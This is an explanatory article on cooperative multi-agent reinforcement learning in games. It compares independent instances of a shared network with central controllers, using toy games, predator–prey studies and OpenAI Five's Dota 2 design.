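# Independent Instances Versus Central Control in Cooperative Game AI

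## What it means to control a team with one controller or with several

In many games, several characters play on the same side, such as a squad of soldiers, a football team, or two cooks in one kitchen. Software can control such a team in two ways. Under independent-instance control, each character has its own instance, a running copy of a controller with its own memory, which picks only that character's actions. Under central control, a single controller picks the actions of every character on the team. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is the best-known team of independent instances. Its five instances were copies of one trained network, so "independent" here does not mean "separately trained". The distinction matters because copies of one network and separately trained agents can behave quite differently as teammates.

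### Learning to act from reward

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the results of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation (what its character can see, its health, the time left), picks an action (move, shoot, wait) and receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells it the correct action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves users on the ground. Staying above the crowd earns reward now, but if the battery is low, the drone may earn more over the whole flight by leaving to recharge. The agent therefore has to maximise its total reward over time, and most methods count later rewards a little less than earlier ones.

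A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into probabilities over its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

Most team games are also partially observable, meaning each agent sees only part of the game's state. An enemy that walks behind a hill is still there, but the agent's current observation no longer includes it. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Many game-playing networks therefore carry an internal summary from step to step, which is the instance's memory.

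An agent learning a team game also needs teammates and opponents to practise with. In self-play, copies of the agent fill these roles, so the opponents improve as the agent does, and designers need neither human partners nor hand-written opponents. But the agent practises only with players that share its habits.

### The two kinds of control

Take a team of n characters. Write oᵢ for everything that character i has observed so far and aᵢ for its next action. The joint action is the combination (a₁, …, aₙ) of what all the characters do at one moment. Under independent-instance control the probability of a joint action is a product:

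π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

The multiplication signs mean that, once the observations are fixed, each instance draws its action at random and independently of the others. The instances can still work as a team, since their policies may have adapted to one another during training, and two characters that see the same enemy can both react to it. But no instance can adjust its action to the one a teammate is choosing at that moment.

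A central controller uses one policy, π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ), which need not factor into a product of separate policies for each agent. Amato describes a controller that keeps the histories of all the agents and, at each step, chooses an action for each of them and collects the resulting observations. The team is in effect a single agent, so any single-agent learning method applies to it.

A central controller can carry out any combination of separate policies, but most central policies can't be split into separate policies, one for each agent. Amato counts the deterministic policies for four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, over ten steps. The number of decentralised policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of central policies has roughly 2 × 10²⁸ digits. The best central controller is therefore never worse than the best set of independent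 instances, and in small games it is possible to prove exactly when the two are equal. However, training may not find the best central controller, because there are more policies to search.

### How fast the joint actions multiply

If five characters have ten actions each, separate policies need 5 × 10 = 50 outputs in total, one probability for each action of each character. A controller that listed every joint action would need 10⁵ = 100,000. With ten characters and five actions each, separate policies still need 50 outputs, but Bista counts 9,765,625 joint actions. The possible combinations of observations multiply in the same way.

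These figures often appear as an argument against central control, but they only tell against a controller that lists all the combinations, and there is no need to do so. By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy can take the form

π(a₁ | o) × π(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × π(aₙ | o, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where o stands for everything the team has observed. The controller picks an action for one character, then an action for the next character given that choice, and so on down the team. Five characters with ten actions each now require five choices among ten options. As Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note, this sequential form keeps the full expressive power of a joint policy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, is Amato's example of a central controller that samples a large action piece by piece.

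The drawback of this saving is that the choices happen one after another, and each depends on the earlier ones. An older approach, the coordination graph, instead assumes that the value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents. This makes the best combination of actions easier to find, but the approach cannot represent games whose value is not such a sum.

### Four questions that people run together

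Writers use "independent" and "centralised" for at least four different facts about a team, so a description of a system is clearer if it states each fact separately.

Under parameter sharing, all instances use the same network weights and differ only in their inputs and memory. Separately trained agents learn their weights in different networks or different training runs. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) describe the trade-off in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A shared network uses data more efficiently because it learns from every agent's experience, but it does not specialise by role. Separate networks specialise more easily, but they need more resources as the team grows and usually take longer to train.

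Each instance may receive only its own character's view, or all instances may receive the team's pooled view. Pooling alone does not create a central controller, because five instances could all receive the complete state of the game and still make five separate random draws.

A team reward gives every member the same number. This encourages everyone to work toward the common goal, but makes it harder to tell whose action caused the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If four characters win a fight while a fifth wanders about, all five receive the same reward. Individual rewards make credit easier to assign, though Gross and colleagues warn that such rewards may not match what the team needs.

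A team is under central control if one decision-maker picks its actions together, and under independent-instance control if not. The answers to the other three questions don't determine which kind of control a team has.

Papers use both "independent" and "centralised" for the same basic arrangement, in which copies of one network act on separate inputs. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies Independent PPO (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard training algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update). "Independent" here means that each agent learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment, but the agents share one set of network weights. Gross and colleagues call training "centralised" when all agents share a network, although each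 agent still passes its own observation through that network and selects its own action.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone because teammates are changing too, so an action that worked earlier may fail later. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that an agent may be unable to tell whether a bad result came from chance in the game or from a teammate trying something new.

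Training usually takes place in a simulator, however, which can expose the full state and every agent's observations and actions. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this information while the agents learn but not when they play. In a common version, a second network, the critic, estimates how well the team is doing. The critic may receive the full state during training, and its estimates guide the changes to each agent's policy. Once training ends, the designers can discard the critic, and each agent acts only on its own input.

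The idea of training agents centrally and then having them act separately is older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. Amato traces it to work on team decisions from the 1950s, in which a planner worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member a part. He says that nobody, to his knowledge, has defined the idea formally. He interprets it broadly to include any central information or coordination that the agents have during learning but lack during play. This includes parameter sharing, since the agents must pool their experience to train one network.

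More central information does not always help. Amato reports that critics with the whole team's information and critics with one agent's information are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. In practice they often perform similarly, though the central ones sometimes do worse.

The alternative, which *ACPO* (2026) calls centralised training with centralised execution, uses the joint policy during play as well as training. The paper also lists a hybrid in which separate policies learn to imitate a joint policy before play begins. The hybrid's weakness is that an agent cannot reproduce the joint policy's behaviour where that behaviour depends on information the agent lacks during play.

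The table places these arrangements against the four questions, as they stand during play.

| Arrangement | Weights | Observations | Reward | Actions picked together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing with independent instances | Same for all | Usually each agent's own | Team or individual | No |
| Separately trained agents | Different | Usually each agent's own | Team or individual | No |
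| Centralised training with decentralised execution | Same or different | Each agent's own (pooled only in training) | Usually a team reward | No |
| Central controller | One policy for the team | Pooled | Team reward | Yes |

The first three rows can overlap. A team may consist of copies of one network that were trained with a central critic but each act alone. Two agents with different networks may also have learned together in a single run, which makes them much less separate than agents that never trained together.

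### Two robots at a narrow door

Two robots face each other across a door wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. The team scores 1 if exactly one robot goes. It scores 0 if both go and collide, or if both wait. The robots receive identical observations and must choose simultaneously. Fu and colleagues analyse this problem as the XOR game, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

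Let the robots run copies of one policy that goes with probability p. The chance that exactly one goes is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = ½, where it equals ½. Two fair coins are therefore the best that identical instances can manage, and they fail half the time. If the policy is deterministic, so that p is 0 or 1, the robots always do the same thing and always fail. No amount of further training helps, because the limit lies in what the policies can represent.

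A central controller succeeds every time because it chooses both robots' actions together. It can output "left robot goes, right robot waits", or it can toss one coin to decide which robot goes first.

Identical instances also succeed every time if each receives its own number, 1 or 2, as an extra input. The shared network can then learn that number 1 goes and number 2 waits. The instances still have the same weights and pick their actions separately, but their different inputs allow different outputs. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this agent indication and proves that it lets one shared network learn behaviour suited to each agent, even when the agents have different abilities.

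Robots with two different networks can also solve the door problem, provided that they learn together. If one goes with probability p and the other with probability q, success is certain only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Independent instances can therefore succeed every time, but only by fixing in advance who goes. This choice is a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if all partners follow it. If robot 1 comes from a training run that settled on "robot 1 goes" and robot 2 comes from a run that settled on "robot 2 goes", both will go and collide.

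Fu and colleagues tested a longer version of the problem, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and each must reach the other's starting point. Every step incurs a penalty that grows with the distance still to travel. Copies of one network without an identity input scored −0.64. With an identity input they scored −0.48, the best possible score, and two separate networks trained together did equally well. Fu and colleagues advise always including agent-specific information in the policy's input.

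A third remedy uses chance. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) starts from a 1980 result by the computer scientist Dana Angluin that identical, anonymous processors cannot settle on different roles by deterministic rules. They can if each draws a random number and announces it. At the door, the robot with the higher number goes, and the scheme fails only on a tie. With k random bits each, the chance of success is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is one half for a single bit and 1,023 in 1,024 for ten. The robots now communicate before they act, though each still picks its own action. In the paper's experiments, a method built on this idea always succeeded in the two-player game. Six standard methods succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions, and never when they took the most probable one.

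When agents share a policy but aren't told which agent they are, larger teams can suffer far more than small ones. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an even number n of agents, each choosing between two actions. The team scores only if the first half of the agents all pick one action and the second half all pick the other. Copies of one policy with no identity input reach at most 2/2ⁿ of the best score, which is one half for two agents, one eighth for four and 1/512 for ten.

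Real games probably don't often present this problem in so pure a form, because two characters rarely receive identical inputs. Characters stand in different places and have different histories, and a shared network can use those differences to tell them apart, as it would use a number. When Patil and colleagues ran their method on a task of collecting food that reappeared at random places, removing the random ordering made little difference, because differences in the environment already distinguished the agents. Repeated attempts also help. If each robot at the door flips a fair coin and they can try again after each failure, they have only a 1 in 32 chance of still being stuck after five attempts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest something similar for StarCraft battles, where a hard simultaneous choice may break into a sequence of easier ones.

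## Small games in which the difference can be calculated

### When separate instances lose nothing

At the narrow door, two instances that have learned fixed roles do as well as a central controller. The best set of independent instances also scores exactly as much as the best central controller in a large class of games, those in which all team members observe the same things and receive the same reward, and any opponents follow a fixed rule.

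This is because a central controller in such a game is a single agent, and a single agent never needs to act at random. If it chose among several complete plans by rolling a die, its expected score would be the average of the plans' scores, and at least one plan must score as much as the average. Some fixed plan, with one joint action for every possible history of observations, is therefore optimal. If each instance has a copy of this plan and knows which character it controls, the instances can carry it out without a central controller. They all have the same history, so they look up the same joint action, and each performs its own part.

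For example, five soldiers who can all see the whole battlefield may do best by attacking the weakest enemy together, or the leftmost one if two are equally weak. The instance controlling each soldier can identify the target without messages from the others.

The argument is about the best possible play, which training may not find. The instances must also hold the same plan, like the robots at the door. But central control can raise the best possible score only where one of the conditions fails, and in very small games the gain is easy to calculate.

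### A coin that only one player sees

Player A sees the result of a fair coin toss. Player B does not, and must press a button for heads or tails. The team scores 1 if B's button matches the coin and 0 otherwise.

A central controller has A's observation when it picks B's action, so it scores 1 every time. If A and B are separate instances that cannot communicate, B presses heads with some probability b, whatever the coin shows. The expected score is

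½b + ½(1 − b) = ½

for every value of b, so no amount of training helps.

Separate instances do worse here only because B lacks information. If B's instance also received A's view, or a one-bit message from A, the two instances would score 1 while still acting separately. A visible action would also work. If A moves first and B can see the move, the pair can adopt a convention that a step to the left means heads. Characters in most team games act repeatedly in sight of one another, so they seldom know as little about what their teammates see as B does here, though a move used as a signal may serve no other purpose. Central control also adds less if B has some information of its own. With a clue that is right 80% of the time, B scores 0.8 alone, and a central controller adds only 0.2.

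### Two defenders who must be unpredictable together

In this game, both instances see everything, but they face an opponent that adapts to them. Two defenders each leave a building by the left or right door while the opponent watches one of the doors. The defenders score 1 if they pick the same door and the opponent watches the other one. The opponent knows the defenders' policies but not the outcomes of their random choices.

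Any fixed plan scores 0, because the opponent watches whichever door defeats it. A central controller can toss one coin and send both defenders the same way, so the team scores ½ on average whatever the opponent does.

Independent instances must randomize separately. Suppose they choose the left door with probabilities p and q. The defenders succeed with probability pq if the opponent watches the right door, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if it watches the left. The opponent picks the door that gives them the smaller chance. With p = q = ½, both chances equal ¼. This is the best the defenders can do, because the product of the two chances is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both exceed ¼.

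The gap widens as the team grows. By the same argument, n defenders with separate coins score at most 1/2ⁿ (1/32 for five defenders), while a central controller still scores ½.

Separate instances can recover all of this if they share a source of random numbers that the opponent cannot see. Each instance reads the same secret bit and uses it to pick its door. In a longer game they may not need the shared source, since one defender can move first and the other can follow. The full loss arises only when the defenders must choose at the same moment, against an opponent that has learned how the team plays.

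### The difficulty of finding the best separate policies

The best policies for these games fit on a few lines. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no efficient general method exists for finding the best policies in larger games. They asked whether, given the complete rules of a game and a target score, some policy reaches the target on average within a limited number of steps. How hard this question is to answer depends on who makes the decisions and what they observe.

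| Who decides | What the deciders observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The full state | P-complete |
| One controller | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more separate agents | Each a different part of the state | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those it can solve with memory limited in the same way, though perhaps in a very long time. For a problem in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so the problem in the last row is not in P. If a widely believed conjecture holds, solving it takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

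The result holds even for two agents whose observations together reveal the whole state, as in the coin game. If a central controller pooled the observations in such a game, the problem would move from the last row of the table to the first.

Bernstein and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about tiling a huge board, where rules determine which tiles may lie side by side. Their game picks two squares at random and assigns one to each agent. Each agent learns only its own square and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents can avoid penalties on average only if both answer from the same complete, legal tiling, so finding good policies for the game is as hard as solving the puzzle. An agent's best answer for one square depends on what its partner would answer for every square the partner might have received.

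The theorem concerns the worst case and a guarantee of reaching the target. Learning programs offer no such guarantee but may still find good policies. They have a different difficulty, which appears even in a game with nine joint actions and no hidden information.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game. Agent A chooses a column and agent B chooses a row at the same time, and both receive the number in that cell. They play many times.

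| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is plainly (a0, b0), but the agents do not know the table. They use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action brings. In a repeated game like this one, an agent that takes action a and receives reward r changes its estimate by

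Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and the estimate is 0, a reward of −30 moves it to −3. Over many rounds the Q-value approaches the average reward for that action, given whatever the partner has been doing.

Early in training the partner is mostly experimenting. If B picks its rows at random, A's three actions earn on average

- a0: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
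- a1: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 ≈ −7.7
- a2: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ 3.7

For B, the averages are −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2. So A comes to prefer a2 and B comes to prefer b2, and together they score 5 when they could have scored 11. The action a0 is excellent if B plays b0 but terrible if B chooses at random. If B played b1 and b2 equally often, it would have to play b0 about 65% of the time before a0 became A's best choice.

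Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one does better when paired with arbitrary partner actions. An equilibrium here is a joint action that no agent can improve by changing its own action alone. The effect can occur without penalties. In one of their examples, one joint action gives a reward of 10, but each agent's part in it gives 0 with any other partner action. Two other actions give between 5 and 7 in any combination. With a partner that acts at random, the action that could earn 10 averages 3.3, while the safest action averages 4.3.

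An agent could instead rate each action by the highest reward it has ever brought. In the climbing game, this makes a0 and b0 look best straight away. But if rewards are partly random, such an agent can prefer an action that once gave 12 and usually gives nothing to one that always gives 10. Wei and Luke's method therefore starts close to this optimistic rule, while partners are still making arbitrary choices, and gradually moves toward rating actions by their average reward. In their tests on a range of cooperative games, it ranked in the top group more often than any of the other methods for independent learners.

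### A partner that is also learning

The agents in the climbing game move from (a2, b2), which pays 5, to (a1, b1), which pays 7. While A keeps playing a2, B discovers that b1 pays 6 and switches to it. Now that B plays b1, A discovers that a1 pays 7 and switches too. They stay there because both receive −30 if either agent alone tries its part of the best joint action.

The value of a1 to A changed as B's behavior changed, even though the rules stayed the same. Its average payoff was −7.7 against a random partner, 0 while B played b2, and 7 once B had moved to b1. This problem, called non-stationarity, arises because the partner's learning changes the environment that the agent is learning about. The usual guarantee that single-agent Q-learning finds the correct values therefore no longer applies.

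Claus and Boutilier show that, under certain conditions, the agents will still almost surely reach some equilibrium. Both must keep trying all their actions, but experiment less over time. The equilibrium they reach may not be the best one, and each later switch takes longer because they experiment less. In their run of the climbing game, the move from a payoff of 5 to a payoff of 7 took many hundreds of rounds.

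A central learner would avoid the whole problem. It would keep nine Q-values, one for each joint action, and choose (a0, b0) after trying each of them. Claus and Boutilier tested an arrangement between the two, which they call joint-action learners. Each agent sees what its partner did and keeps a value for every joint action, but still chooses only its own action. To do so, it estimates from past rounds how likely the partner is to play each action b, and rates its own action a by

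EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b) × P(b)

with the sum running over all the partner's actions.

Joint-action learners have much more information than independent learners, but they did only slightly better. In a simple game where matching choices score 10 and mismatches score 0, they coordinated somewhat sooner over 100 trials. The difference was small because the formula averages over the partner's behaviour, which gives nearly the same value that an independent learner gets from experience. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner may have a perfectly accurate table, including the 11 in its corner, and still choose a2 because it predicts that its partner will play at random.

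A second game has an adjustable penalty, k. Two joint actions give a reward of 10, and a safe one gives 2. If the agents aim for different 10-point joint actions, the reward is k. All other combinations give 0. With a partner that acts at random, each risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners were less likely to reach a good outcome in this game when the penalty was heavier, and they say that independent learners follow the same pattern.

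Joint values became useful when Claus and Boutilier changed how the agents used them to choose actions. One version rated each action by its best possible joint result, weighted by how likely the partner was to play the matching action. With a penalty of −10, agents using this rule reached one of the two best joint actions every time. Without the weighting they did badly, because both risky actions looked equally promising and the agents had no way to coordinate on one.

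### Hunters that share what they see

An earlier study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), looked at what else learning agents might share. Hunters that could see only a limited distance chased randomly moving prey on a grid. Tan compared independent hunters, which did not communicate, with hunters that shared their current observations, past experience or learned policies.

Sharing policies or experience sped up learning, but the hunters ended at the same level as hunters that learned independently. In the simplest version, both hunters used and updated one policy, an early form of parameter sharing. Tan assumed that one hunter would store the policy, receive the other's observations and tell it which actions to take. Each action still depended only on one hunter's view, so the hunters played as independent instances even though the one storing the policy resembled a central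 controller.

Sharing observations helped only if the hunters could see far enough. When they could see only a short distance, sharing made training worse, because a hunter could not stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

The largest differences came when a capture required two hunters at or next to the prey. Independent hunters learned to head straight for the nearest prey. When there were two prey, the hunters often chased different ones and failed, and they could not learn to avoid this because they could not tell whether the partner was near or far. When Tan added the partner's position to each hunter's observation, the hunters learned more slowly at first, since they had many more situations to learn, and then clearly overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their views of the prey did better still. The extra observations helped even with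 a single prey, where both hunters already had the same target.

No team in the study had a central controller. "Independent" meant that a hunter knew nothing about its partner. The results therefore support giving instances more information, but they do not show whether one decision-maker should choose the team's actions.

### Independent and central Q-learning in a predator–prey game

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) studied that question in a similar game in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*. Two predators chase two prey, which are also learning. At each step, every agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. A predator can capture a prey alone by ending a step on the same cell. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps.

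The grid was either 5×5 or 8×8, with a few obstacles. Predators and prey were equally fast, or one side or the other could move two cells at a time. Stamina was either limited or unlimited, which made six settings on each grid. Each agent trained for 200,000 episodes, and every main condition ran with 10 random seeds, each with its own layout of obstacles. All the learners stored their values in tables, so no difference could come from the behavior of a neural network.

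The two main methods that Atif and colleagues compared were these:

- In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a table of values for its own five actions and learns from its own reward.
- In central Q-learning, a team keeps one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the sum of its members' rewards. Each agent then rates its own actions by averaging over everything its partner might do, with all the partner's actions weighted equally.

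The second method learns centrally, but its agents still choose their actions separately. They resemble Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, except that each agent always assumes its partner is equally likely to take any action. In the climbing game, such agents would choose a2 and b2 even with a perfect table. Atif and colleagues therefore added joint-execution central Q-learning, the only version with full central control, in which the team finds the best joint action in the table and both agents carry it out.

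Central Q-learning without joint execution did worse as both predator and prey, on both grids. Atif and colleagues tested each method in both roles against both kinds of opponent, which gave 24 comparisons per grid. Central Q-learning was significantly worse in 22 of them on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture their prey, and its prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

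Part of the gap came from the reward. On the small grid, with equal speeds, unlimited stamina and the same method on both sides, switching independent learners to the summed reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and replacing their separate tables with a joint one added another 4.3. In a smaller test with five times as many training episodes, the gap roughly doubled. It also depended on the extra rewards that Atif and colleagues gave predators for approaching prey, and prey for keeping away. Without these rewards, the gap shrank to at most 1.4 steps in the equal-speed games they tested.

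### Whether the predators worked together

A short capture time may only mean that each predator is good at hunting alone. Atif and colleagues therefore measured coordination separately, after training, and wrote down their predictions for the small grid in advance. They used seven measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the predators' nearest prey are different |
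| Catching together | How often both predators are within one step of a captured prey |
| Flanking | How often two predators near the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation |
| Partner swap | How much longer captures take with a partner from another training run, or a random one |
| Pair beats its parts | How much the two gain from hunting together, beyond what each adds alone |
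| Prey spacing | How far apart the prey stay |

The partner swap resembles the cross-play tests used for Hanabi and Overcooked. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 5. Each trained predator adds 3, so two that ignored each other should make about 8. If the trained pair makes 10, the extra 2 come from hunting together. Atif and colleagues counted a team as coordinated only if the pair made more captures than the predators' separate contributions would predict, and the predators also flanked prey or caught them together more often than random predators did.

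By this standard there was very little coordination. On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of methods and settings. But they flanked less in 21 of the 24, mostly approaching from the same side, and the pair outperformed its parts in only two. Two predators that each run toward the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Both cases in which the pair outperformed its parts involved independent learners, and the advantage disappeared when the agents always took their best move instead of moving randomly 10% of the time. There were no such cases on the large grid. Central Q-learning produced no more coordination than independent learning, and the partner swap showed no consistent difference between them.

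Joint execution helped substantially in only one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina. There, predators that acted on the best joint action needed 23.7 steps for their captures, compared with 40.8 for the averaging version. This 42% reduction appeared with all 10 seeds. The pair also outperformed its parts and flanked more, but it didn't meet the full definition because it caught prey together no more often than random predators did. In the small grid's other settings, joint execution helped little or not at all, and in one it slowed captures by 5.7 steps. On the large grid, it was 6% to 15% slower in every setting.

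The likely reason is that the larger table was mostly empty. Four agents can be placed in about 280,000 ways on the small grid and 11.3 million on the large one, and each placement allows 25 joint actions. In 14% to 27% of the situations the team met on the small grid, it had never tried the joint action that the table rated best. On the large grid, the figure was 80% to 94%. A central controller gains little from picking the best-rated joint action if it has no experience of that action. Atif and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

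### A coding default that picked the winner

The same lack of experience also led to ties between untried actions. All values in the tables started at zero and most rewards were negative, so an action that an agent had never tried usually looked better than those it had. Standard code for independent Q-learning breaks such ties by taking the first action in the list, which in this game was a move to the right, whereas the code for central Q-learning broke them at random.

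On the large grid, this detail changed which of the two methods did better. The table shows episode length under central Q-learning minus episode length under independent Q-learning, with the detail handled the same way in both.

| Setting on the 8×8 grid | Independent learners take the first tied action | Both methods break ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
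| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

Independent learning had shorter episodes in five settings with the usual code, while central learning had shorter episodes in five with matched code. On the small grid, where the agents had visited almost every possible state many times, the tie rule changed the result by at most 2 steps.

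The large-grid agents had learned enough to beat random players in every setting, which is an ordinary check, but most of their moves were still choices among actions they had never tried. The habit of moving right also made teammates' moves look related, so move dependence rose in all 12 cases that Atif and colleagues examined, without any gain in real coordination.

This also limits what we can conclude about central control from their main result. The episodes in the right-hand column that favour central learning are short mainly because central learning's prey are easy to catch, and the role-by-role comparisons still go against central learning. More importantly, a single predator could always capture prey, so the game never required teamwork. Tan found the clearest benefits of cooperation when a capture needed two hunters. Atif and colleagues built a version with that rule but did not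 run it.

### Finding coordination failures without playing the game

Tables and exhaustive comparisons are infeasible in most games, so a developer may want a method that needs less computation to find the situations in which a trained team goes wrong. Gross and colleagues propose looking for disagreement between the agents' Q-values. Agents that share a reward should expect similar total rewards from the same starting position. If one agent's best action has an estimated return of 100 and its teammate's best has 20, at least one estimate is probably wrong, and the two may be about to act on incompatible plans.

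DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value in a starting position and adds up the differences between every pair of agents. It first measures this total in 25 trial episodes and sets a threshold that about one position in ten will exceed. After that, it runs only episodes whose starting positions have totals above the threshold. Checking a position takes one pass through each agent's network and requires no play.

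In one test game, a "speaker" that cannot move must tell a "listener" which landmark to go to. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% from random starting positions. With separately trained networks, filtering random positions by disagreement raised the failure rate from 5% to 11.4%. A search program that evolves difficult starting positions reached 10.8% without the filter and 22.7% with it. The search and filter together found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

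The method did not always work. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, it made no useful difference, because most failures occurred without any large disagreement. In one version of a game where agents must spread out over landmarks, filtered random positions led to fewer failures than unfiltered ones. A low reward may also come from one agent playing badly. In the two-agent version of the landmark game, with separate networks, the agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and in 21.7% of the others, so failure often involved poor coordination but was not the same thing. Under partial observability, a disagreement can be correct, since one agent may have seen a danger its teammate has not.

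Disagreement predicted failure better when the agents had separate networks. In the two-agent landmark game, it exceeded the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failed episodes and 37.6% of successful ones. When both agents used the same network, the figures were 26.2% and 25.2%, so disagreement was useless for predicting failure during play. Copies of one network can disagree only because they receive different inputs, and disagreement will not reveal a mistaken estimate that both copies share.

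## OpenAI Five: five copies of one network

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Both sides also have a steady stream of creeps, weaker units that walk towards the enemy base without any player controlling them. Heroes collect gold from creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

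A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units, and players call the rest the fog of war. Teammates share vision, so an enemy that one hero can see is visible to all five players.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have made the agent more complicated. Each instance therefore controlled a single hero.

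### One decision, step by step

The game runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five picks actions every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per hero in a game. At each decision, five copies of one neural network run side by side, one for each hero.

The input comes from the game's programming interface rather than the screen, and consists of about 16,000 numbers. Most of them describe up to 189 units, such as heroes, creeps and buildings. The numbers for each unit include its position, the direction it faces, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 decisions. Heroes have further numbers for their abilities, items and level. Units hidden by fog are left out, except enemy heroes, which keep the values from when the team last saw them.

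Because teammates share vision, the five copies receive nearly the same numbers. Only a few kinds of input depend on which hero a copy controls, including the distance and direction from that hero to every other unit, whether the hero is attacking each unit, a small map of the terrain around the hero, and the hero's previous action. These make up roughly 2,000 of the 16,000 numbers, based on the counts Berner and colleagues give for each kind of input. Many of them repeat shared information in another form. For example, a copy that knows which hero it controls could calculate the distances from the positions that all five copies receive.

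The network condenses all this into one vector, a list of numbers that summarises the state of the game, and appends a description of the controlled hero. This description serves the same purpose as the number 1 or 2 given to the robots at the narrow door. The network computes it from data about the hero, including its abilities and items, so one set of weights can play any of the 17 heroes. Every training game used a random line-up.

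After one more layer and a brief exchange between the copies, the vector reaches a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next and learns what to keep and what to discard. OpenAI Five's LSTM has 4,096 units and contains 84% of the network's weights. Each copy has its own hidden state, so the team has five separate memories.

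The LSTM's output determines the probabilities of the possible actions, and each copy samples an action for its own hero. The main part of an action is its kind, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. There are at most 30 kinds, and about eight were available at a typical moment in the games against Team OG. The other parts are a target unit, a point on a 9-by-9 grid, and a delay of up to three frames. Some kinds of action don't use all of these parts.

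The game runs for four more frames while the copies compute their actions, so an action based on one observation takes effect at the next. A hero therefore needs between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react to anything unexpected, including a teammate's move.

### One set of weights, trained in one run

All five copies use the same 158,502,815 weights, which came from a single ten-month training run. Each time step in the training data contained all five heroes, so the network learned from all five at once. In 80% of the training games, the opposing team also used the latest weights, so one network played all ten heroes. In the other 20%, the opponents used older weights.

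OpenAI Five played its heroes with copies of one network rather than separately trained agents. Every teammate in training was another copy, so the network never had to adjust to teammates with different habits.

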